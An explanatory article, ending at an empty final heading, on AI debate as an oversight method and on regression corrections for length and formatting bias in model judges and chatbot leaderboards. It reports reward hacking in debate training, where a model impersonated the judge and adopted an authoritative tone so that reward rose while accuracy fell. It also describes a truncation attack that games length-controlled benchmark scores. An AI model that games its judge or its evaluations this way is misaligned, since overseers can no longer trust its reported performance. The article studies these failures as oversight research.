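# Statistical control of style and length when models judge competing arguments

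## Judged debates and the model behind pairwise comparison

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems, the debaters, defend opposing answers to a question. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads their arguments and picks a side. The judge's choice, or the probability the judge gives to one side, is the verdict. Verdicts depend partly on the length, layout and tone of the arguments. These features also affect the pairwise votes that public leaderboards use to rank chatbots, and the people who run the leaderboards estimate the effect statistically and subtract it. It is less clear that this correction suits debates, where one of the two answers is supposed to be true.

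### The debate protocol

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the scheme as a game in *AI safety via debate*. Two agents see a question and each states an answer, then they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. If the question is where to go on holiday, one agent might answer Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first agent points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second can reply that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The traveller can follow each step without having known any of this beforehand.

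Under the proposal, agents train by debating copies of themselves, much as Go programs learn through self-play, and are rewarded for winning. After training, a user can ask for an answer without a debate. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, honesty is the best way to win, and a judge can train a system well beyond the judge's own abilities. Irving and colleagues regarded the claim as empirical. They hoped that debaters would persuade with subtle arguments and counterpoints "rather than misleading salesmanship".

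Their first test gave the debaters little room to persuade through style. Two programs debated which handwritten digit an image showed, and they could argue only by revealing single pixels to an image classifier. With six pixels, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose them.

Most later experiments use prose and fix the sides in advance, so that one debater has to defend a wrong answer. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had people, most of them experienced competitive debaters, argue about short stories the judge had not read. Judges found the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% under "consultancy", a baseline in which the judge questions a single adviser who has a 50% chance of defending the wrong answer. With GPT-4 as the debater, the difference disappeared.

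Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from language models on the same kind of question. Their debaters wrote simultaneously for three rounds, under a word limit, and software marked each quotation that matched the story. Model judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% for model and human judges who saw only the question and the two answers.

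Those two studies put the judge at a disadvantage by hiding a text. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) instead used scientific topics that laypeople seldom know, with no text hidden. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. These mixed results are a problem because training needs far more verdicts than people have time to give, so model judges would have to supply most of them.

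### Winning as a training signal

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Google DeepMind on debates about mathematics problems. The model played both "Alice", who solved a problem, and "Bob", who criticised her solution. A weaker judge, which stayed unchanged, then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the fraction r of votes she received, and Bob's was 1 − r. The experimenters knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

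Training with a critic, Bob, raised Alice's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the correct answers themselves gave 77.3%. Without a critic, Alice learned to exploit the judge's errors, which researchers call reward hacking. Her solutions took on an authoritative tone and came to include commentary that impersonated the judge, and her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge stayed about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. But in preliminary runs with no word limit for Bob, his critiques grew long and he won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead to hacking the judge by default unless designers restrict the players.

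A judge's preference for presentation does more damage in a debate than on a chatbot leaderboard. Someone who votes for a neatly laid-out chatbot answer may simply like neat layout, and a ranking that reflects this is not obviously wrong. A debate has a right answer, and both debaters, often copies of one model, can use length and layout, so a judge who rewards these helps a dishonest debater as readily as an honest one. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on human judges in which rhetorical manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward whichever side used it. Debates are held because the judge knows less than the debaters, but this also means the judge cannot check much of the content and may lean on surface cues. Training then amplifies any cue that wins. Where nobody knows the correct answers,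 which is the situation debate is meant for, the rewards would not reveal the problem.

### Log-odds, logistic regression and the Bradley–Terry model

To subtract the effect of style from a verdict, statisticians work with log-odds, because effects can be added on that scale. Effects on probabilities don't add in this way, since an advantage that raises one debater's chance of winning from 50% to 60% cannot raise another's from 95% to 105%. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of winning. A 60% win rate means odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, and log-odds of 0.405. An even contest has log-odds of zero, and a 40% win rate has log-odds of −0.405.

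The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives each competitor i a strength θᵢ and sets the log-odds that i beats j equal to the difference between their strengths:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = θᵢ − θⱼ

Suppose debater A beats B 60% of the time, and B beats C 60% of the time. A is then about 0.405 stronger than B and 0.81 stronger than C, so the model predicts that A will beat C 69% of the time, even if the two have never debated each other.

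Many leaderboards report strengths on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) uses the usual conversion, which multiplies the strength by 400/ln 10 (about 173.7) and adds 1,500. The 1,500 is a convention, since only differences between ratings are meaningful. A 60% win rate corresponds to a difference of about 70 points.

| Win rate | Odds | Log-odds | Elo difference |
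|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.405 | 70 |
| 69% | 2.25 | 0.811 | 141 |
| 75% | 3 | 1.099 | 191 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.197 | 382 |

In practice, logistic regression is used to estimate the strengths from the verdicts. It models the log-odds of a yes-or-no outcome as a weighted sum of inputs and finds the weights that make the observed outcomes most probable. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a voting platform for questions about scientific literature, represents each comparison as a row of data with a column for every competitor. The row holds +1 for the competitor in first position, −1 for the one in second, and 0 for all others. The fitted weights are the strengths. A tie counts as half a win for each side.

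*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used this method for the best-known leaderboard of its kind, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes on more than fifty models. It had earlier reported Elo scores, but switched to Bradley–Terry coefficients because they are better suited to statistical estimation. Traditional Elo scoring updates ratings after every game, so the result can depend on the order of the games, whereas the regression uses all the comparisons at once.

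Giving each competitor a single strength is a simplification, because it cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Chiang and colleagues accept this and compute their margins of error with a method that remains valid in large samples even when the model is wrong, although the margins then apply to the best-fitting strengths and not to the true win probabilities. The regression is useful here because it can include other variables. If one adds the difference in word count between the two texts, the regression estimates a weight for length alongside the strengths.

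Style can also make the true side less likely to win even when it favours neither side on average. Suppose the content alone would give the true side log-odds of 0.405, a 60% chance of winning, and that one debater, chosen at random, presents better by an amount worth 1 unit of log-odds to the judge. The true side wins 80% of the time when it presents better and 36% of the time when it presents worse, which averages to 58%. If better presentation is worth 2 units, the average falls to 54%. Style acts as noise here, and the more weight the judge gives it, the closer the true side's average chance of winning gets to 50%.

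### Persuasiveness and judge accuracy

Researchers measure how often a debater wins separately from how often the judge reaches the truth. Khan and colleagues define a debater's win rate as the share of questions on which the judge picks that debater's answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so they average the results from before and after the debaters swap sides. A debater whose average is above half is the more persuasive one. Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge picks the true answer when two copies of the same debater argue. Unlike win rate, this requires ground-truth labels, the known correct answers. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) uses the same two definitions.

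How persuasiveness relates to accuracy depends on the set-up. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) gives the example of solving a system of equations, where the most convincing answer is also the most accurate because it is easy to tell who is right. For other questions, the relation has to be measured. In a tournament among twenty debaters, Khan and colleagues gave each debater one Elo rating for defending correct answers and another for defending incorrect ones. The rating for correct answers was higher, and the gap widened as debaters became more persuasive overall. Judges were therefore more accurate with more persuasive debaters, but they were less accurate with more persuasive consultants. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) later obtained a gain in judge accuracy by training debaters, which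 earlier attempts had not.

These results are encouraging, but they do not show that persuasiveness is harmless in general. The debaters in the tournament worked under strict word limits and could quote the story in a form the judge could trust, which removed some of the easier ways to win.

### Three uses of a verdict

What a style-loving judge costs depends on what the verdicts are for.

Judged debates can be used to rank debaters. A ranking pools many verdicts, so random errors largely cancel. The effects of a debater's habits do not cancel, because a wordy model is wordy in nearly every debate and the judge's bias toward length raises its rating. For ranking, it is enough to know the average effect of style.

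Judged debates can also be used to decide a single question. There is then no pool of debates to average over, and the debaters' ratings are irrelevant, especially if the debaters are copies of the same model. The concern is how much presentation influenced that one verdict, and an average effect may be a poor guide to that.

The verdict can also supply a reward, as in the mathematics experiment above. Training can work even when individual rewards are quite noisy, but not when the judge makes a consistent error that debaters can learn to trigger. A correction that works well on a fixed set of debates may stop working once the debaters train against it. The judge's exact probability can matter too. Michael and colleagues scored their human debaters by the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to their answer, so a debater gained by moving the judge from 60% to 70% even though the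 winner stayed the same.

### Known biases of judges

Length is the best documented bias. Khan and colleagues found that model judges favour longer arguments even when these are worse. Debates provide less evidence about formatting. With a judge that Kenton and colleagues had deliberately weakened, the trained critic began using bold type and capitals, but the experiment did not isolate their effect on the verdict. A model judge may also change its choice when the same two answers swap positions. Model judges are overconfident too, reporting probabilities more extreme than their accuracy justifies. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its choice after a position swap while remaining more than 98% confident.

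Running the judge twice, once in each order, and averaging the results corrects for position. Length and tone can't be swapped this way without rewriting the arguments, so a statistical adjustment estimates their effect instead. If a judge gives a long argument a 69% chance against a short one, and the regression estimates that the extra length adds 0.405 to the log-odds, then subtracting that effect leaves log-odds of 0.405, or a 60% chance. This is an estimate of the verdict the judge would have given if both debaters had presented their arguments alike.

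## Style control on AI leaderboards

In the summer of 2024, some of Chatbot Arena's rankings looked wrong to people who used the models. GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, shared sixth place with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the much larger Claude 3 Opus was sixteenth. LMSYS, the research project that ran the site, suspected that voters were rewarding length and layout. Its August 2024 blog post *Does style matter?* introduced a correction called "style control". The site has since become a company, now called Arena (formerly LMArena), and still uses the method.

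### The regression step by step

LMSYS calls each comparison a battle. For battle i, it recorded the outcome Yᵢ, which is 1 if the left-hand answer won and 0 if it lost. It also recorded which two models competed as a row Xᵢ, with +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for every other model. An ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking requires only Xᵢ and Yᵢ.

Style control adds a second list, Zᵢ, with one entry per style covariate. LMSYS chose four. The first is the answer's length in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The other three are counts of headers, bold passages and lists in Markdown, the markup that chatbots use for formatting. Each entry compares the two answers and is positive when the left-hand one has more of the feature. The list could include any measurable feature, and LMSYS mentions words typical of refusals as another candidate.

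The model for a single battle is then

P(left wins) = σ(Xᵢ·β + Zᵢ·γ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here β contains one strength for each model and γ one style coefficient for each feature. If A is on the left and B on the right, the log-odds that A wins are

β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Software searches for the values of β and γ that together minimise the average "binary cross-entropy" over all n battles:

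(β̂, γ̂) = argmin (1/n) Σ loss( σ(Xᵢ·β + Zᵢ·γ), Yᵢ )

The loss for one battle is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the actual outcome. When the formula gives the left-hand answer a 60% chance of winning, the loss is 0.51 if that answer wins and 0.92 if it loses.

LMSYS estimated the model strengths β and the style coefficients γ in the same fit. If it had estimated the strengths first and then looked for style effects in the residuals, the strengths would already have absorbed much of the effect of each model's usual style. In the joint fit, information about γ comes largely from variation within pairs. Models A and B meet on many prompts, and A does not write the longer answer every time. If A does better when its answer is the longer one, the length coefficient goes up. All models share the same γ, so every pair contributes to its estimate.

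Suppose that A beats B in 60% of their battles, a log-odds of 0.405, and that A tends to write more. If the length coefficient times A's usual length advantage is 0.300, the remaining difference in strength is a log-odds of 0.105, which corresponds to a win rate of 52.6%. On the Elo scale, A's lead falls from about 70 points to 18.

Arena describes its scores as coefficients multiplied by 400, plus 1,000, which matches the Elo scale if the coefficients are base-10 logarithms. A keeps about a quarter of its lead whatever the multiplier. A 52-point correction would be large. In October 2026, 52 points separated the top model (1,526) from the model in twenty-sixth place (1,474) in Arena's text ranking without style control.

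When a model is compared with itself, the +1 and −1 fall in the same column and cancel, so the battle carries no information about the model strengths β and only the style term remains. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a filter, added in October 2025, that discards these battles, which occur when the site briefly serves one model from two sources. They are rare on a leaderboard but normal in AI debate, where the debaters are often copies of one model. A regression on verdicts from such debates cannot estimate model strengths, and it can explain the verdicts only by style unless the analyst adds other variables that describe the arguments.

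### Dividing by the total length

LMSYS did not enter the plain difference in length. It divided the difference by the combined length of the two answers:

z = normalise( (length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B) )

Two answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 20 tokens, and so do two answers of 20 and 40, but a reader barely notices the difference in the first pair, while in the second pair one answer is twice as long as the other. Dividing the difference by the pair's combined length gives about 0.02 (20/1,020) for the first pair and about 0.33 (20/60) for the second.

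The fraction depends only on the ratio of the two lengths. An answer twice as long as its rival scores 1/3, one three times as long scores 1/2, and no answer can score more than 1. An answer of 2,000 tokens against one of 1,000 therefore gets the same score as 40 against 20. This assumes that readers respond to both pairs in the same way, which the data might not support.

LMSYS used the same fraction for the Markdown features, where it works less well because the counts are small and often zero. An answer with one bold phrase scores 1 against an answer with none, and so does an answer with twenty. If neither answer has any, the fraction is 0/0 and the analyst has to choose a value, most naturally zero.

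The outer step, "normalise", puts the four features on a common scale so that their coefficients can be compared. The usual way is to divide each feature by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies.

### What changed in the 2024 ranking

LMSYS fitted the regression with all four features, with the Markdown features alone, and with length alone. The style coefficients were as follows.

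| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

With all four features in the regression, the length coefficient is eight times the next largest. If a unit is one standard deviation, an answer one unit longer than an otherwise equal rival wins about 56% of the time, and one with one more unit of bold type wins 50.5% of the time. LMSYS called length the dominant factor and the Markdown effects second-order. The 0.300 in the worked example corresponds to a length advantage of about 1.2 units.

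The Markdown coefficients add up to 0.211 when the regression omits length and 0.074 when it includes length. Long answers tend to contain more lists and headers, so omitting length makes the formatting coefficients include part of the effect of length. A style coefficient, such as the one for lists, therefore depends on which other features the regression includes.

Several models changed places. Ranks repeat because models whose margins of error overlap can tie.

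| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Grok-2-mini fell furthest, by twelve places, and GPT-4o-mini fell by five. LMSYS also wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but in the overall ranking it stayed sixth while some of the models it had tied with fell. The changes were similar on prompts the site classes as hard, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from second to a tie for first, Claude 3 Opus rose from fourteenth to seventh, and GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to eleventh.

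Claude 3 Opus gained eight places from the Markdown control and only two from the length control, although length has a much larger coefficient. The correction for a feature is its coefficient multiplied by how far the model differs from its opponents on that feature, so a small coefficient can still move a model whose style is unusual. In the Markdown-only regression, omitting length also inflates the formatting coefficients.

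The new ranking better matched the impression that Claude deserved a higher place. This is weak support for the method, because that impression had prompted the analysis and there were no correct answers to check the votes against.

LMSYS pointed out that the study was observational. Nobody had assigned lengths at random, so length may be a proxy for something else that voters value. LMSYS gave the example of an answer that works through a reasoning question step by step, which is longer and also more likely to be right. The length coefficient then includes some of the value of the reasoning, which the control removes. LMSYS said it wanted to run randomised trials on length and Markdown. This error might lower a model by a few places on a chatbot leaderboard, but in a debate it could penalise the honest side for the extra sentences it needs to prove its case.

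### From option to default

Style control began as an alternative view of the leaderboard and later became the default. The date of the switch has to be inferred, because Arena's changelog starts in July 2025 and has no entry for it. When LMArena relaunched its site in May 2025, it presented style control as one of several features and did not call it the default. Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard*, an automated copy of the leaderboard from 12 June, still listed models by their uncontrolled rank, with the style-controlled rank in a second column. The copy may have come from the old version of the site, which stayed online after the relaunch.

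Arena probably made style control the default in the summer of 2025, with 26 August the latest plausible date. That day it announced that it was "defaulting" its new search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, an exception that makes sense only if style control was already the default elsewhere. By October 2026 the uncontrolled text ranking was the one with a special label on Arena's site. According to the ranking history that Arena released as a dataset, the company keeps both versions for text, vision, search and document questions. Its image, video and web-development rankings have only one version.

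The style features in use appear to be the same four as in 2024. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* included 140,000 conversations from the spring and summer of 2025, with token and Markdown counts "for style control" and no other style measurements. In October 2026, Arena's *How It Works* listed the original analysis and a later one on sentiment among the company's research, but did not specify which features the rankings use. The later analysis, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emoji counts and emotional tone to the original features, but Arena has not announced that either became part of the standard ranking.

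The 2025 data also showed that the style coefficients had stayed fairly stable over time, even though the models on the site had changed. This stability gives some support for applying a coefficient from old votes to new ones. It is weaker evidence that a coefficient would hold for a judge in debate training, because the debaters adapt to that particular judge.

Arena has changed the rest of its fitting method more than the style terms themselves. Since July 2025 it has weighted each battle in inverse proportion to how often battles of its kind appear, so that heavily sampled models do not dominate the fit. It also now computes margins of error from a formula instead of refitting the model on many random resamples of the votes. LMArena has published the code, which treats style as one case of "contextual features" that an analyst can attach to any contest, including basketball games. Arena's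 *FAQ* lists the ease of adding such features as one reason for using the Bradley–Terry model.

### Loading time in SEAL Showdown

In September 2025 the data company Scale AI launched a rival leaderboard built on the same regression. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes an internal chat application that occasionally interrupts an ordinary conversation to show the user two anonymous answers to the latest message, one from the model the user has been talking to and one from a challenger. The user can prefer the left or right answer, or mark both as good or both as bad.

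Scale's baseline regression contains two terms besides the model strengths. One is an intercept, a constant added to the log-odds of the left-hand answer, which can account for a preference for one side of the screen. The other indicates which answer came from the model already in the conversation. Scale then adds the differences in token count, number of Markdown elements, and loading time as style covariates. It describes the token covariate as a plain difference, whereas Arena divides the difference by the total.

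In the raw votes, length is strongly associated with winning. The left-hand answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. (The figures do not total 100%, presumably because of ties.) These percentages overstate the effect of length itself because they do not account for which models wrote the long answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the wordiest models, ranked first without any controls and fourth with the length control. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from fifth to tenth.

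Loading time is the unusual covariate. Users saw both answers arrive on the screen together and tended to prefer the slower one. Scale suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but says some unmeasured factor might explain the pattern. Controlling for loading time alone moved the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1, which reasons at length before it answers, from second place to seventh, and the version without extended thinking from second to fourth.

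Whether that correction is fair depends on why the answer was slow. A preference for slowness itself looks like bias, since waiting doesn't improve a text. But a model may be slow because it reasoned more, in which case the control also removes some of the benefit of that reasoning. In Scale's direct comparisons, the thinking versions of Claude did better than the ordinary ones on hard prompts but had little advantage on the easier prompts that made up most of the data. The control therefore probably removed less deserved credit on this mix of prompts than it would have on hard prompts alone.

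Different controls can also move the same model in opposite directions. OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text without Markdown, rose from ninth place to fifth when Scale controlled for formatting alone, but was ninth again with all three style controls. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose to third under the loading-time control, fell to tenth under the length control, and finished eighth under all three. These rankings are all "style-controlled" and use the same votes, but the same model's position differs by as much as seven places between them.

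### Arena's terms for position and organisation

In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of its one-to-one chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. On 12 May it started counting votes from these battles in its rankings, after finding two biases in them. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models did better when the earlier turns came from a model made by the same organisation. Arena controlled for both by adding columns to the regression for its text, vision, search and document rankings.

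The column for the first bias, "is_direct_battle", marks the battles that grew out of ordinary chats. It acts as an intercept for those battles alone, adding a constant to the left-hand answer's log-odds. The second column, "same_org_indicator", marks battles in which the two models share an organisation. Since neither column describes an answer's style, they show that the regression can adjust for any nuisance an analyst can measure, including how the vote took place.

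If the site places models on the left and right at random, a preference for the left favours no model in the long run and mostly adds noise. The other bias does not even out, because an organisation whose models already attract many chats will more often have a model continuing from its own earlier turns. The organisation's popularity would therefore affect its scores.

The coefficients for screen position and user are more reliable than the one for length, because models are randomly assigned to a side of the screen and to a user's conversation. Response length depends on the model and may be correlated with quality.

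"Bias" may be the wrong word for the second effect. In the 2025 data, LMArena found that Google's Gemini models won less often in later rounds of a conversation, but that the decline was smaller when the preceding answer came from another Gemini model. LMArena took this as a sign that the models perform better when they follow another Gemini answer. If that is right, voters were right to prefer those answers, and the new term removes a real difference in quality. Arena still has good reason to remove it, because a ranking should compare models on equal terms.

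## Length-controlled win rates

AlpacaEval is an automatic chatbot benchmark in which a language model replaces Arena's voters. The model under test answers 805 fixed instructions. A judge built on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo, and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. A run costs less than $10 and takes under three minutes, so developers can repeat it often while training a model.

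AlpacaEval randomised the order of the two answers but at first did not control for length, because the human annotators in its data also preferred longer answers. After it became a public leaderboard, it became clear that models could raise their win rates substantially by writing more. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) therefore estimated what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. This length-controlled win rate became the benchmark's default score.

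### The equal-length prediction

Dubois and colleagues first fit a logistic regression to the judge's probabilities, then use it to predict the result at equal length. For a tested model m, a baseline b and an instruction x, the log-odds that m wins are

(θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh( (length_m − length_b) / s ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γₓ

The first term is the difference in strength, as in the Bradley–Terry model. In the second, φ is the length coefficient and s is the standard deviation of the length differences. The formula doesn't subtract the average difference, so zero still means equal length. Tanh flattens out at 1 and −1. It is 0.76 for an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and 0.96 for an answer two standard deviations longer, and a third adds almost nothing. Arena's fraction depends on the ratio of the two lengths, whereas here 300 extra characters count the same on a short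 answer as on a long one.

In the third term, γₓ measures how hard each instruction is for the baseline, which may, for example, be weak at coding. The ψ coefficients let this difficulty affect each model differently. Including the term accounts for some variation that would otherwise look like noise, which makes the other estimates more precise.

To get the controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues drop the length term and average the predicted probabilities over the instructions:

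LC win rate = 100 × average over x of σ( θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γₓ )

Suppose a model's strength is 0.405 below the baseline's, its length coefficient is 0.6, and its answers are one standard deviation longer. If we ignore the instruction term, length adds 0.6 × 0.76, or about 0.46, to the log-odds. The model then wins 51% of the comparisons, but its predicted win rate is 40% if the answers are equally long.

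LMSYS estimated one length coefficient for all models on its leaderboard. Dubois and colleagues estimate a separate one for each tested model, so adding a new model leaves the old scores unchanged. The models share only the instruction difficulties, which come from an earlier joint fit and stay fixed. With 128 models, there are 1,189 parameters and about 103,000 comparisons, but each model's own three coefficients depend on just 805 comparisons. If a model's answers are always much longer than the baseline's, few of those comparisons provide evidence about how it would do at equal lengths.

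Length control is harder to apply in small experiments. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) uses the AlpacaEval method to compare translations. It puts the requirement for length control at about 400 items per comparison, so it reports raw win rates for the separate translation directions. A debate experiment with a few dozen questions per pair of debaters would fall well short of that number.

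The method also scores a model as a whole rather than its individual answers. Ayyagari (2026) points out in *Pinned and Still Unstable* that length control changes the aggregate win rate but none of the individual verdicts. To adjust the verdict in a single debate, an analyst would have to subtract the length term from the judge's log-odds in that debate.

In debates between two copies of one model, the strengths cancel, as they do in Arena's regression. The ψ coefficients also cancel, so with the length term at zero the formula predicts a 50% win rate for every question. Giving each argument its own unrestricted strength does not solve this, because comparisons then cannot separate quality from length, as Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*

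### Ties and swaps

Dubois and colleagues wanted to keep two properties of the raw win rate. A system compared with itself scores 50%, and if m beats b 60% of the time, b beats m 40% of the time.

The first property holds because every difference in the formula is zero when the baseline's answer is compared with itself. The log-odds are then zero, and σ(0) is one half.

The second property follows from exchanging m and b. The strength difference, the difference between the ψ coefficients, and the length difference all change sign. Since tanh(−t) = −tanh(t), the whole length term also changes sign, provided that the pair keeps the same φ. The log-odds therefore go from t to −t, and because σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t), the two win rates add up to 100%. The equal-length prediction has the same properties, since it only leaves out the length term.

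An analyst can add other terms, such as the difference in the number of lists, and preserve both properties as long as each term is zero for identical answers and changes sign when the answers are swapped. A cruder correction, such as dividing each side's win rate by its relative length, can produce win rates that don't add up to 100%, which makes them unusable in a zero-sum debate. If one side writes twice as much as the other and wins 60% of the time, this correction gives 30% for the longer side and 80% for the shorter one, a total of 110%.

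### Effect on the scores

Dubois and colleagues tested how easily a model could change its score by writing longer or shorter answers. They ran six models under the standard prompt, a prompt that asked for as much detail as possible, and a prompt that asked for concise answers with all the necessary information. The win rates, in per cent, were as follows.

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Standard: raw | Standard: controlled | Verbose: raw | Verbose: controlled |
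|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

Without length control, the baseline could beat its own standard answers 64.3% of the time just by adding detail. With length control, its win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across the six models, length control reduced the normalised standard deviation over the three prompts from 25% to 10%.

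Results for individual models varied widely around that average. On the log-odds scale, the gap between the concise and verbose prompts shrank by 78% for the baseline and almost disappeared for Mixtral, but it shrank by only 42% for Claude 2.1 and the older GPT-4, and it grew slightly for Alpaca. The remaining gap is not necessarily bias, because a model that tries to be concise may leave out something useful, and a good correction should let the judge penalise that. The prompts changed the content of the answers as well as their length, so the experiment can't separate bias from a fair penalty for missing information.

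The control also reordered the leaderboard. The win rate of the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters against the baseline's 2,049, rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, and the model gained twenty places. A fine-tuned Mistral model that averaged 2,521 characters fell from 33.2% to 29.7% and lost eight places. Proprietary models generally rose because their answers were shorter, while the biggest losses were among open models trained on preference feedback. Dubois and colleagues thought this was consistent with developers having tuned open models to suit the benchmark's bias toward long answers.

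### The truncation attack

A developer who knows the formula can exploit it by cutting most answers to a few characters and keeping intact only those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. The model then loses with the short answers and wins with the rest, so a regression can attribute all the losses to brevity. The win rate it predicts for equal lengths then includes wins on instructions for which the model had no good answer.

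Dubois and colleagues truncated GPT-4's answers. The truncated answers had a raw win rate of 3.7%, but their length-controlled win rate, without any safeguard, was 25.9%.

The safeguard is regularisation, which adds a penalty to the quantity that the fit minimises. The penalty grows with the square of the length coefficient φ, so the fit attributes poor results to the model's strength first and to length only for what remains. The penalty is weak enough to have no noticeable effect on models that aren't gaming the metric. It reduced the truncated set's score to 12.2%, which is still more than three times the raw figure, so the attack still partly works.

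The attack as tested would not have helped a developer, because the ordinary, untruncated versions of GPT-4 on the leaderboard all had controlled win rates of 30% or more. But a developer might do better by shortening only the answers that were going to lose anyway. A debater trained on adjusted verdicts would have the same incentive, and could learn to write almost nothing when it has the weaker side.

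Two simpler corrections existed at the time. The length-balanced win rate averages the model's win rate on instructions where it wrote more than the baseline and its win rate on those where it wrote less. The length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference.

| Score | Spread across prompts | Gain from truncation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 26% | 0.0 |
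| Length-controlled | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 15% | 40.8 |

Dubois and colleagues give the raw spread as 26% in this comparison and 25% elsewhere. Length balancing does so badly because truncation can leave only a handful of strong answers in the "longer" group, which still counts for half of the score. Normalisation resists truncation better than the regression, but Dubois and colleagues preferred the regression, which did better on the other measures and gives a result that people can read as a win rate.

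### Agreement with Chatbot Arena

In the most quoted result, a comparison of 38 models, length control raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means that both rank the models in the same order. The improvement had a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. There was also little room to improve, since the two simpler corrections had already reached 0.95 and 0.96.

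Agreement with Arena is weak evidence that a judge's choices are correct. Dubois and colleagues called Arena a "silver standard" and said that its voters might respond to surface features more than to facts. They made the comparison in the spring of 2024, before LMSYS introduced style control, so they used a ranking in which longer answers still had an advantage. A closer match with that ranking suggests that the GPT-4 judge had liked length more than Arena's voters did, but it doesn't show that the remaining preference was correct. Removing the effect of length completely might even have lowered the correlation with Arena.

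In the human annotations behind AlpacaEval, annotators chose the longer answer 64% of the time when one answer was clearly longer. A rule that always picks the longest answer agreed with the majority of annotators on 62.2% of the examples, compared with 65.7% for a single annotator measured against the majority of the others. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, crowd-workers often favour style over factuality.

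A judge can also rank models sensibly while getting many individual questions wrong, because stronger models tend to be both more accurate and better at writing. Testing whether length control makes individual verdicts more accurate requires ground-truth labels, which neither benchmark's preference data includes.

### Use and criticism since 2025

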